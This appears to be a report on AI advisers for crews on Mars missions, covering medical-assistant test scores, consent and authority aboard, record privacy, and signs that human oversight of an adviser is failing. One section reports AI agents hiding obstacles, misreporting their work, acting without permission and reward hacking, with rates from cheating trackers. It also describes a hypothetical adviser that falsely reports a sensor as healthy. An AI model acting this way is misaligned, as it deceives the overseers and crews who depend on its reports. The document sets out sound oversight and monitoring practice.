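Press reports, such as Jacobs's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*, call these figures "diagnostic accuracy". NASA's slides use the safer term "Scores". In an earlier round by Nelson and colleagues, two models scored 75 and 78.5 percent on an exam that covered the introduction, history-taking, physical examination, treatment and communication as well as diagnosis. A score of 74 percent therefore does not mean that the assistant diagnoses flank pain correctly 74 times in 100. It may have identified the kidney stone and lost marks on treatment. The abstract by Nelson and colleagues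 reports lower scores for treatment than for diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues report "77-88% accuracy vs. physician", which does not fit the 74 percent, and they do not explain the difference.

The correlations between examiners' marks ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, which Nelson and colleagues describe as strong agreement. But correlation measures only whether marks rise and fall together. If one examiner always gave 20 points fewer than another, their marks would still correlate perfectly.

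Three cases are also very few. Even with no failures in three cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate would be 63 percent. The scores are for Llama 3.1, an open model that is now well behind the best. A current model might do much better, but it would need to be tested on the same exam, as would a smaller model chosen to fit the onboard computer.

More simulated cases would narrow the uncertainty but not remove it. Simulated patients are not ill, so the cases can't show whether a treatment would have worked. They also leave out the exhaustion or fear for a friend that a crew member might feel, and patients who hide symptoms to stay on the flight roster. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not cover all the decisions a medical officer will face or all the conditions of spaceflight. Their slides place this type of exam one level below performance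 in practice. They also give no scores for a non-physician working from a paper checklist like the one on the space station, so it is unclear how much the assistant would improve on the checklist.

### What the expert workshops proposed

Wojdecka and colleagues asked how a crew and an AI should share medical decisions. They interviewed 25 experts, including flight surgeons, astronauts and engineers, and ran design workshops with three to 15 participants. In the workshops, experts acted out medical problems on a Mars mission with a crew of four. Some played the patient or the medical officer, and one played the AI.

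The proposed roles are based on what the AI and people each do well. The AI watches for changes around the clock, compares data, calculates probabilities and gives refresher training. People handle the unexpected, make the ethical judgements and look after one another. If a physician is aboard, the AI acts as a specialist assistant. It takes on more of the work if the physician is absent or incapacitated.

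In one scenario, an astronaut due to walk on Mars conceals severe sleep loss and refuses to discuss it with the AI, which eventually alerts the medical officer and ground control. To handle such cases, the workshops proposed giving each astronaut a private health interface, separate from the crew's, and agreeing before launch which risks justify involving others. For minor problems, the AI could issue an "excuse note" that gets someone out of a task without giving the reason.

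In the other, less reassuring scenario, an astronaut feels a sharp pain in the hip during a spacewalk, and the AI simplifies its display, gives a painkiller and notifies the crew. Wojdecka and colleagues want an AI to take over more as a person becomes less able to cope, although people could still override it. But a patient in pain still has the right to refuse a drug. The astronaut could approve a particular drug and dose before going outside, or a crewmate could ask for consent over the radio. When a medical officer can no longer cope, control should pass to the next trained person, assisted by the AI.

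These are design proposals, and the workshops did not test whether they improve care. The organisers replaced some diagnoses with "Condition A and B" to keep the experts' attention on trust.

### Severe flank pain during a blackout

Suppose a crew of four is eight days into a three-week communications blackout on the way to Mars. The engineer wakes with severe pain on the left side, between the ribs and the hip. A kidney stone is a likely cause, since bones lose calcium in weightlessness and some of it ends up in the urine. The medical officer is a geologist with a few months of medical training. This example simplifies the medicine.

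| What happens | Who decides | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10. The engineer wakes the medical officer. | The patient decides whether to accept an examination. | Questions to ask, such as whether the patient has had a stone before |
| 03:25. The medical officer takes the patient's temperature, tests the urine and scans both kidneys. | The medical officer chooses the tests, and the patient agrees to each. | Guidance on where to hold the probe, and help in reading the image |
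| 04:00. There is blood in the urine but no fever, and the left kidney is swollen. | The medical officer makes the diagnosis. | A list of causes with a stone at the top, and the findings that would point to something else |
| 04:10. The medical officer offers a painkiller and a drug for nausea. | The patient accepts or refuses. The flight surgeon's standing orders set the drugs and doses. | A check against allergies, dehydration and other medicines |
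| 07:00. The engineer cannot work. | The commander reassigns the work, on the medical officer's advice. | How long the drugs will affect alertness |
| 21:00. The patient has a fever of 38.7 °C. | The patient and the medical officer decide on antibiotics. The commander must also agree if this would use the crew's reserve. | A warning that fever with a blocked kidney is an emergency, and the number of doses left |
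| The next morning, the fever is worse. | The patient decides whether the crew may try to drain the kidney, if the flight surgeon approved the procedure before launch. | The approved procedure, one step at a time |

The flight surgeon cannot take part during a blackout but still shapes treatment through the standing orders, which tell the medical officer which drugs to give without asking. Doses should come from those orders, not from the AI assistant, because of its weaker scores on treatment. For anything the orders don't cover, Garcia and colleagues envisage the medical officer deciding independently and taking responsibility. The medical officer should also write to the flight surgeon throughout the blackout, so that the messages are ready to send when the link returns.

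The swollen kidney suggests a blockage, but ultrasound misses many stones, so the scan cannot settle the diagnosis. The thermometer and the urine test are independent checks. When the fever starts, the crew should begin antibiotics without waiting for certainty, because an untreated infection behind a blockage can kill within days, while an unnecessary course uses up supplies.

Whether to drain the kidney is the hardest decision. A hospital would do it promptly, with a specialist passing a tube through the patient's back or up from the bladder. A geologist following instructions on a screen could injure the patient badly, and NASA's three cases are no evidence of how well the assistant would guide such a procedure. The medical officer should tell the patient both of these things, and what is likely to happen without the procedure, before asking for consent. The officer should ask even if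 the patient agreed to a scan on the first night, because that consent does not cover inserting a needle on the second day.

### When the commander and the patient disagree

Suppose a pump in the air system starts to fail on the first morning, and only the engineer knows how to repair it. A strong painkiller would relieve the engineer's pain but make the engineer unfit to work. The commander would like the engineer to take something weaker.

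The commander may explain the danger and ask, but the engineer should decide which drugs to take. The commander has authority over the work, including who does it and whether a sick person is fit for it. The engineer might agree to put off the strong drug for half an hour and talk a crewmate through the repair.

The situation is harder if the patient refuses treatment that the crew needs them to have. If the engineer turns down antibiotics and dies, the other three may die too when the next pump fails. The guideline *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight* notes the same potential conflict between a crew and a member at risk of death. The rule for NASA missions allows the commander to use physical force for everyone's safety but does not specify whether that includes treating someone who refuses.

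There is a good case for ruling out forced treatment before launch for any patient who understands the decision. People who expect it have a reason to hide their symptoms, and a stone treated late is more dangerous to everyone. The commander could still restrain a delirious patient who tried to open a hatch, because that protects the others directly.

The opposite conflict arises when a patient wants more than the crew can spare. If only one course of antibiotics is left, the commander has to weigh this patient's need against that of a possible later patient. The commander should normally give the antibiotics to a patient with a probable infection behind a blocked kidney, since the reserve is meant for such emergencies. If the patient has a mild earache and the mission has a year left, the commander could reasonably ask the patient to wait. The AI can count doses and estimate how often such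 infections occur, but it should not rank crew members by their value to the mission.

A high fever may also leave the engineer too confused to consent, and the crew cannot ask the family in time. Each crew member should therefore record their wishes before launch and name a crewmate to speak for them. In a crew of four, that should be whoever is neither treating the patient nor in command.

If the medical officer is the patient, a deputy takes over. Rajput and colleagues recommend arranging this in advance. The sick officer may still be the best adviser aboard while lucid, but the deputy should control the strong painkillers. If the commander is the patient, the next in command decides on duties and supplies, since nobody should decide whether their own treatment may use the last of the antibiotics.

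### Who sees the record

During Fincke's illness, NASA did not name the patient, and at their first public appearance the crew refused to do so. Fincke identified himself in February, and the diagnosis remains private. Keeping such a secret on board is much harder, because everyone will notice that the engineer has missed breakfast. The rules can still limit who sees the details:

| Who | What they see |
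|---|---|
| The patient | Everything, including what the AI recommended and whether the medical officer followed it |
| The medical officer | The full record of the illness |
| The commander | What work the patient can do, for how long, and which supplies are gone; the diagnosis only if it affects the others' safety |
| The rest of the crew | The change in duties |
| The flight surgeon | The full record, once the link returns |
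| The AI's developers | Only what the patient agrees to share |

The adviser's ordinary technical log, which everyone aboard can read, should contain none of this. Even the stock list can identify a patient, because if a course of antibiotics is missing the day after someone fell ill, the crew can easily guess who took it.

Developers will want the record because a real case is far more useful to them than another simulated one. Removing the name would hardly protect the patient, since anyone who knows the crew could work out which of the four had the kidney stone. The medical officer should therefore ask for permission after the patient has recovered, separately from consent to treatment. Bowers also argues that astronauts' consent to such systems should be continuous, which means they must be able to withdraw it.

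The flight surgeon needs the whole record to treat the patient, but a kidney stone could also count against the engineer when NASA chooses its next crew. A different doctor could judge the engineer's fitness for later flights, using a new examination and only the relevant parts of the record. The engineer would still have to disclose the stone, but not their late-night conversations with the AI.

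## Recognising that the arrangement is failing, and responding

The arrangement between a crew and its AI adviser can fail even when the crew follows every rule it agreed before launch. After six months, for example, the adviser may still be recommending repairs and the commander still approving them, but with nobody really checking the recommendations. No alarm signals this, so someone has to look for it. Little of the evidence on such failures comes from crews with AI advisers, and most comes from aircraft tests, a computer game, astronauts just back from orbit, and AI agents doing office and coding work.

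### Approval becomes automatic

Each time the adviser turns out to be right, checking it feels more like a waste of time. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how this begins, based on about 200 hours of tests with a small plane that could fly itself. The crew's trust slowly rose to a new level, which was justified because the software always held its path in cruise more precisely than the test pilot did. However, the trust curves come from only three engineers and two pilots, who worked them out afterwards from recordings.

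A high acceptance rate is a poor warning sign, because a good adviser will also have one. The time people take to approve recommendations is more useful. If a recommendation takes 20 seconds to read and the commander approves it in four, the commander has not checked it properly. The share of recommendations that someone checked before acting is also useful.

Reducing the number of approvals might help, whereas telling people to be more careful probably won't help for long. If the commander confirms twenty commands a day and seventeen of them adjust the humidity, a standing order can cover those seventeen. The commander is then more likely to think about the other three. Each week, someone should also pick a few accepted recommendations at random and check whether they were right.

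### The crew stops consulting the adviser

The opposite failure can follow a visible mistake. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people each play a computer game twice, working with a robot to move boxes out of a house. For half of them, the researchers made the robot fail in the second game. It broke up to eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and went for three out of order.

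| Average, first game → second game | Robot failed in the second game | Robot worked in both games |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot, out of 5 | 4.15 → 1.44 | 4.15 → 4.02 |
| Seconds to respond when the robot called for help | 15.0 → 30.4 | 12.1 → 7.5 |
| Times the player called the robot for help | 7.0 → 4.9 | 6.2 → 6.5 |

The effects on trust and response time were statistically significant, but the effect on calls to the robot was not.

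A fall to 1.44 was reasonable, since the robot had become a liability. Such a fall becomes disuse if people still avoid the system after someone has fixed it, or if its failure at one task stops them using it for tasks it does well. The experiment cannot show whether either happens, because it ended right after the failures. The robot also made far more mistakes in one game than a crew would tolerate from an adviser in a week, so a single error might do much less damage.

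In a habitat, declining use would appear in the log as fewer questions per fault, or as questions asked after the repair to make the paperwork match. The decline may be harmless if the crew now knows the scrubber well and finds the one-page chart quicker. Or the crew may have gone quiet because mission control reads the logs, in which case the problem is the reporting line rather than the diagnoses. It is worth asking the crew why they use the adviser less before trying to regain their trust.

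A good way to rebuild trust starts with the developers explaining what went wrong and which tasks it affected. The adviser then works through old faults with known causes while the crew watches, and each person predicts how many of the next ten it will get right. The repair is finished when these predictions match the adviser's results. Selva's remark that trust in Daphne-AT rose and fell with its performance suggests that good results would restore much of the trust, though not how quickly. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that a robot might apologise or explain itself, but an apology is less useful because it doesn't help an engineer judge the next diagnosis.

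### Manual skills fade

An engineer who hasn't tested a sensor by hand for eight months will probably be slower at it, and gets no practice if the adviser does the job every time. The clearest sign of lost skill is that drills without the adviser take longer than they used to. Another is that the crew keeps finding reasons to postpone those drills. One remedy is for the engineer to diagnose the next few real faults unaided and look at the adviser's answer only afterwards.

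Spaceflight itself also impairs manual skill, and practice does not fully prevent this. According to *Eye-Head Coordination in 31 Space Shuttle Astronauts during Visual Target Acquisition*, some Shuttle commanders and pilots could not land to the desired standard after missions of less than eight days, despite intensive simulator training. Crews continued to land by hand, with automatic landing as an emergency backup. *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* reports impaired proficiency after landing, based on tests of eight space station astronauts in full-motion simulators.

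The review *Are head-down tilt bedrest studies capturing the true nature of spaceflight-induced cognitive changes?* covers studies in which astronauts put pegs into holes as fast as they could after about six months in space. Eight astronauts did worse with their non-dominant hand straight after landing but were back to normal four days later. Twelve people who had stayed on Earth showed no drop, so a lack of practice between the tests probably doesn't explain the result. In another study, 15 astronauts still had poorer two-handed coordination on the fourth day but had recovered within a month.

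These results don't measure how fast a crew forgets a procedure. They matter most for the first days on Mars, though the effects may differ there because gravity is weaker than on Earth. Thinking seems to hold up better than manual skill. The simulator study reviews earlier research in which reaction time, memory search and mental rotation stayed normal during and after flight, while results for doing two things at once were mixed. A newly landed astronaut might therefore spot a wrong recommendation and still fumble the repair. One person should read out the steps while another does the work, and the crew should postpone delicate jobs for a few weeks where possible.

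### The override comes too late

NASA requires an override, but a sleeping crew might not be able to use it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch during take-off and landing, when the risk felt highest. A crew could not stay that ready to intervene throughout a year in a habitat.

Suppose the adviser will act in 60 seconds unless someone objects. In a drill that starts from the bunks, the engineer takes 15 seconds to wake and recognise the alarm, 25 to reach the panel and 30 to read what the adviser is about to do. The total is 70 seconds, so the override comes ten seconds too late. Only a timed drill from the worst place in the habitat will reveal this, and the crew should repeat it after landing. *Effects of short-duration spaceflight on the execution of critical mission tasks* reports that 36 astronauts took an average of 1.89 seconds to stand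 up and steady themselves before a long mission and 4.24 seconds shortly after it. Ten astronauts on short missions showed no significant change. Two extra seconds rarely matter alone, but walking to the panel probably takes longer too.

The crew could put a second switch beside the bunks or lengthen the countdown. If the hazard allows neither, they can either require approval or hand the response to a simple fixed rule that people have tested in advance.

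### An update changes the adviser

A new version of an AI adviser can be better overall but worse at something the crew depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October 2026 release after internal tests. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. A crew halfway to Mars would need its own tests to find such problems.

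The simplest test is for the crew to run both versions on a fixed set of old cases and compare the results task by task. In a hypothetical set of 50 cases, ten of them sensor faults, the old version gets 45 right, including all ten sensor faults. The new version gets 47 right but misses three of the sensor faults. A crew that compared only the totals would install the new version and lose accuracy on the task the adviser did best.

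The same test should follow any change to the adviser's instructions or document library, because even a small change of this kind had mixed effects on NealAI.

### Authority drifts to whoever operates the adviser

The person who types questions to the AI adviser chooses what to mention, sees the alternatives and passes on the answer. Suppose the engineer does this every day because they are the quickest at it. At first the commander reads each recommendation. By the third month, the commander just asks the engineer what the adviser recommends and agrees to it. The commander still has formal authority, but the engineer now makes the decisions in practice, perhaps without either of them noticing. This is an inference from how crews would use such a system, not an experimental result.

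One sign of failure is that a single person enters nearly all the questions. A better test is to ask the commander, after an approval, what the main alternative was. If the commander does not know, they approved only the engineer's summary. The crew should then take turns operating the adviser, and the commander should read the adviser's original text on any action the crew cannot undo. Except in an emergency, the person who asks the question should not also approve the answer.

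The drift can also run towards Earth, if mission control writes the adviser's standing questions and the crew gets used to answering to them.

### The adviser leaves something out

An omission is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because it leaves the crew nothing on the screen to question. The best recent evidence comes from general-purpose models working as agents, not from habitat advisers.

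In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the name "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that tests should be getting harder and more misleading over time, so matching the older model's scores on the other alignment tests means losing ground.

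The Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, includes a related test of "reward hacking", which records how often an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI labs, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

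The exact rates do not carry over to a habitat, or even to another test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs but has an 11 percent rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. An adviser that only answers questions also has fewer chances to misreport its work than an agent that runs tests and writes up the results. Daphne-AT, which matches readings to a list of known faults, does not work like these models at all.

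The kind of error and its cause do carry over. According to Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. An adviser built on such a model might report that the valves are fine when one never responded to the test. Small rates also add up. If an adviser had one opportunity a day to cheat in this way for 500 days, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean about four false or incomplete reports, and a rate of 4.1 percent would mean about 20.

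A model that runs on board often has open weights, which anyone can download. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. Whoever equips a habitat should therefore test the exact model they plan to install, with the same instructions it will have on board.

The crew on board can compare the adviser's reports with records the adviser does not write. If the adviser reports four valve tests and the valve controller logged three, one test is unaccounted for. The adviser should also be instructed to end every recommendation with a line listing what it could not read, find or test, even if the entry is "nothing". Judging by OpenAI's experience with Codex, this instruction would reduce omissions but not eliminate them.

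### The response ladder

When one of these signs appears, the crew needs a response between ignoring it and pulling the plug:

1. **Verify.** Someone runs an independent check on the suspect recommendation and rechecks a few recent ones of the same kind.
2. **Reduce the permitted level for that task.** If the adviser could act unless vetoed, it now needs approval. If it needed approval, it now only recommends. Its other tasks stay as they were.
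3. **Fall back on written procedures.** The crew handles that kind of fault from charts and manuals. The adviser can keep producing diagnoses in the background for later comparison, but nobody looks at them before deciding.
4. **Isolate it from the controls.** Someone opens a physical switch between the adviser and the equipment. The adviser can still read the sensors, but its commands go nowhere.
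5. **Restore it after tests.** The adviser regains one level at a time, for one task at a time.

The order is for slow problems. If the adviser sends a command outside its permissions, the crew isolates it first and investigates afterwards.

Webb and Hunt recommend specifying before a mission, with some precision, the conditions under which a system's autonomy will change. For a habitat, the rule might be that two wrong recommendations among the last ten of one kind lower the adviser's autonomy by one level. An adviser that is wrong 5 percent of the time would be demoted in about 9 percent of sets of ten, and one that is wrong 25 percent of the time in about 76 percent. The crew can tolerate a few needless demotions, since they mostly cause delay. For a task where delay could kill, the crew should have a tested fallback ready before applying the rule.

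Anyone aboard should be able to reduce the adviser's authority, but raising it should require approval from the commander and, when there is contact, mission control. Otherwise, the person who most misses the adviser's help will restore its authority at the end of a long shift.

Engineers should know what caused the failure before they restore anything. Mission control can look for the cause on an identical copy of the adviser, where the delay hardly matters. The corrected version then has to get the original case right, as well as new cases of the same kind, including some in which a reading is missing and it should report that. If it gets 29 in a row right, its error rate on such cases is probably below 10 percent (0.9^29 is about 0.05). That is enough to let it recommend actions the crew can undo, but letting it act alone requires far more cases.

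### Running the habitat without the adviser

The crew will hesitate to withdraw an adviser if their air supply depends on it. Every essential function therefore needs a simpler underlying system that runs whether or not the adviser is working.

| Function | What keeps it running | What the crew takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Air | A basic controller for the fans and scrubbers, and a carbon dioxide alarm with its own sensor | An hourly look at the gauges, and the one-page fault chart |
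| Cabin pressure | A pressure sensor and a fixed rule that closes the valves | Finding the leak |
| Power and water | Ordinary switches, pumps and automatic cut-offs | Daily meter readings |
| Medical care | The paper checklist and the flight surgeon's standing orders | Checking allergies and stocks by hand |
| Schedule and records | A copy printed every week | Writing the log |

This takes time that the crew may not have. A five-minute round of the gauges every hour adds up to two hours a day, some of it in the middle of the night. The crew will have to drop other work, so they and mission control should agree in advance what it will be. Experiments and spacewalks are the obvious candidates, and the second CHAPEA crew gave up spacewalks during its blackout anyway.

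A full day without the adviser every few months is a better test than an hour's drill, because in an hour nobody will notice that the only up-to-date list of spare parts is stored in the adviser.

### A four-week log

Here is an invented log for a crew that gets 20 recommendations a week:

| Week | Checked before acting | Accepted | Wrong, caught by a check | Wrong, discovered later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
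| 1 | 15 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Known errors fell from three a week to one because the crew checked fewer recommendations. The drop does not show that the adviser improved, since a fifth of the checked recommendations were wrong in each of the first three weeks. The clean result in week 4 means little, because the crew made only two checks, and an adviser that is wrong a fifth of the time would pass both 64 percent of the time.

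Over the four weeks, six of the 32 checked recommendations were wrong, or about 19 percent. At the same rate, about nine of the 48 unchecked recommendations would be wrong, and the crew has discovered one. The real number may be lower, since people tend to check what already looks odd.

The crew therefore starts with the mildest response, which is to draw 12 unchecked recommendations at random and check them against the equipment. Three were wrong. All three concerned airflow sensors, as did five of the six errors caught earlier. In one case, the adviser had reported that a sensor was healthy without mentioning that it had never responded to its test.

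The commander no longer lets the adviser recalibrate airflow sensors, even with approval, and the crew diagnoses airflow faults from the chart. The adviser keeps its role for filters and pumps, but someone now checks every third recommendation, whether or not it looks suspicious. The commander also moves the humidity adjustments to a standing order, because the crew had been approving twenty a week out of habit.

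Mission control runs the same cases on its copy of the adviser and finds that the adviser has been fetching the manual page for an older sensor. Engineers correct the library, and the adviser gets the next 29 test cases right, including those with a silent sensor. It is then allowed to make recommendations again. The engineer, when asked, guesses that five of the next ten airflow diagnoses will be right, which is now too low.
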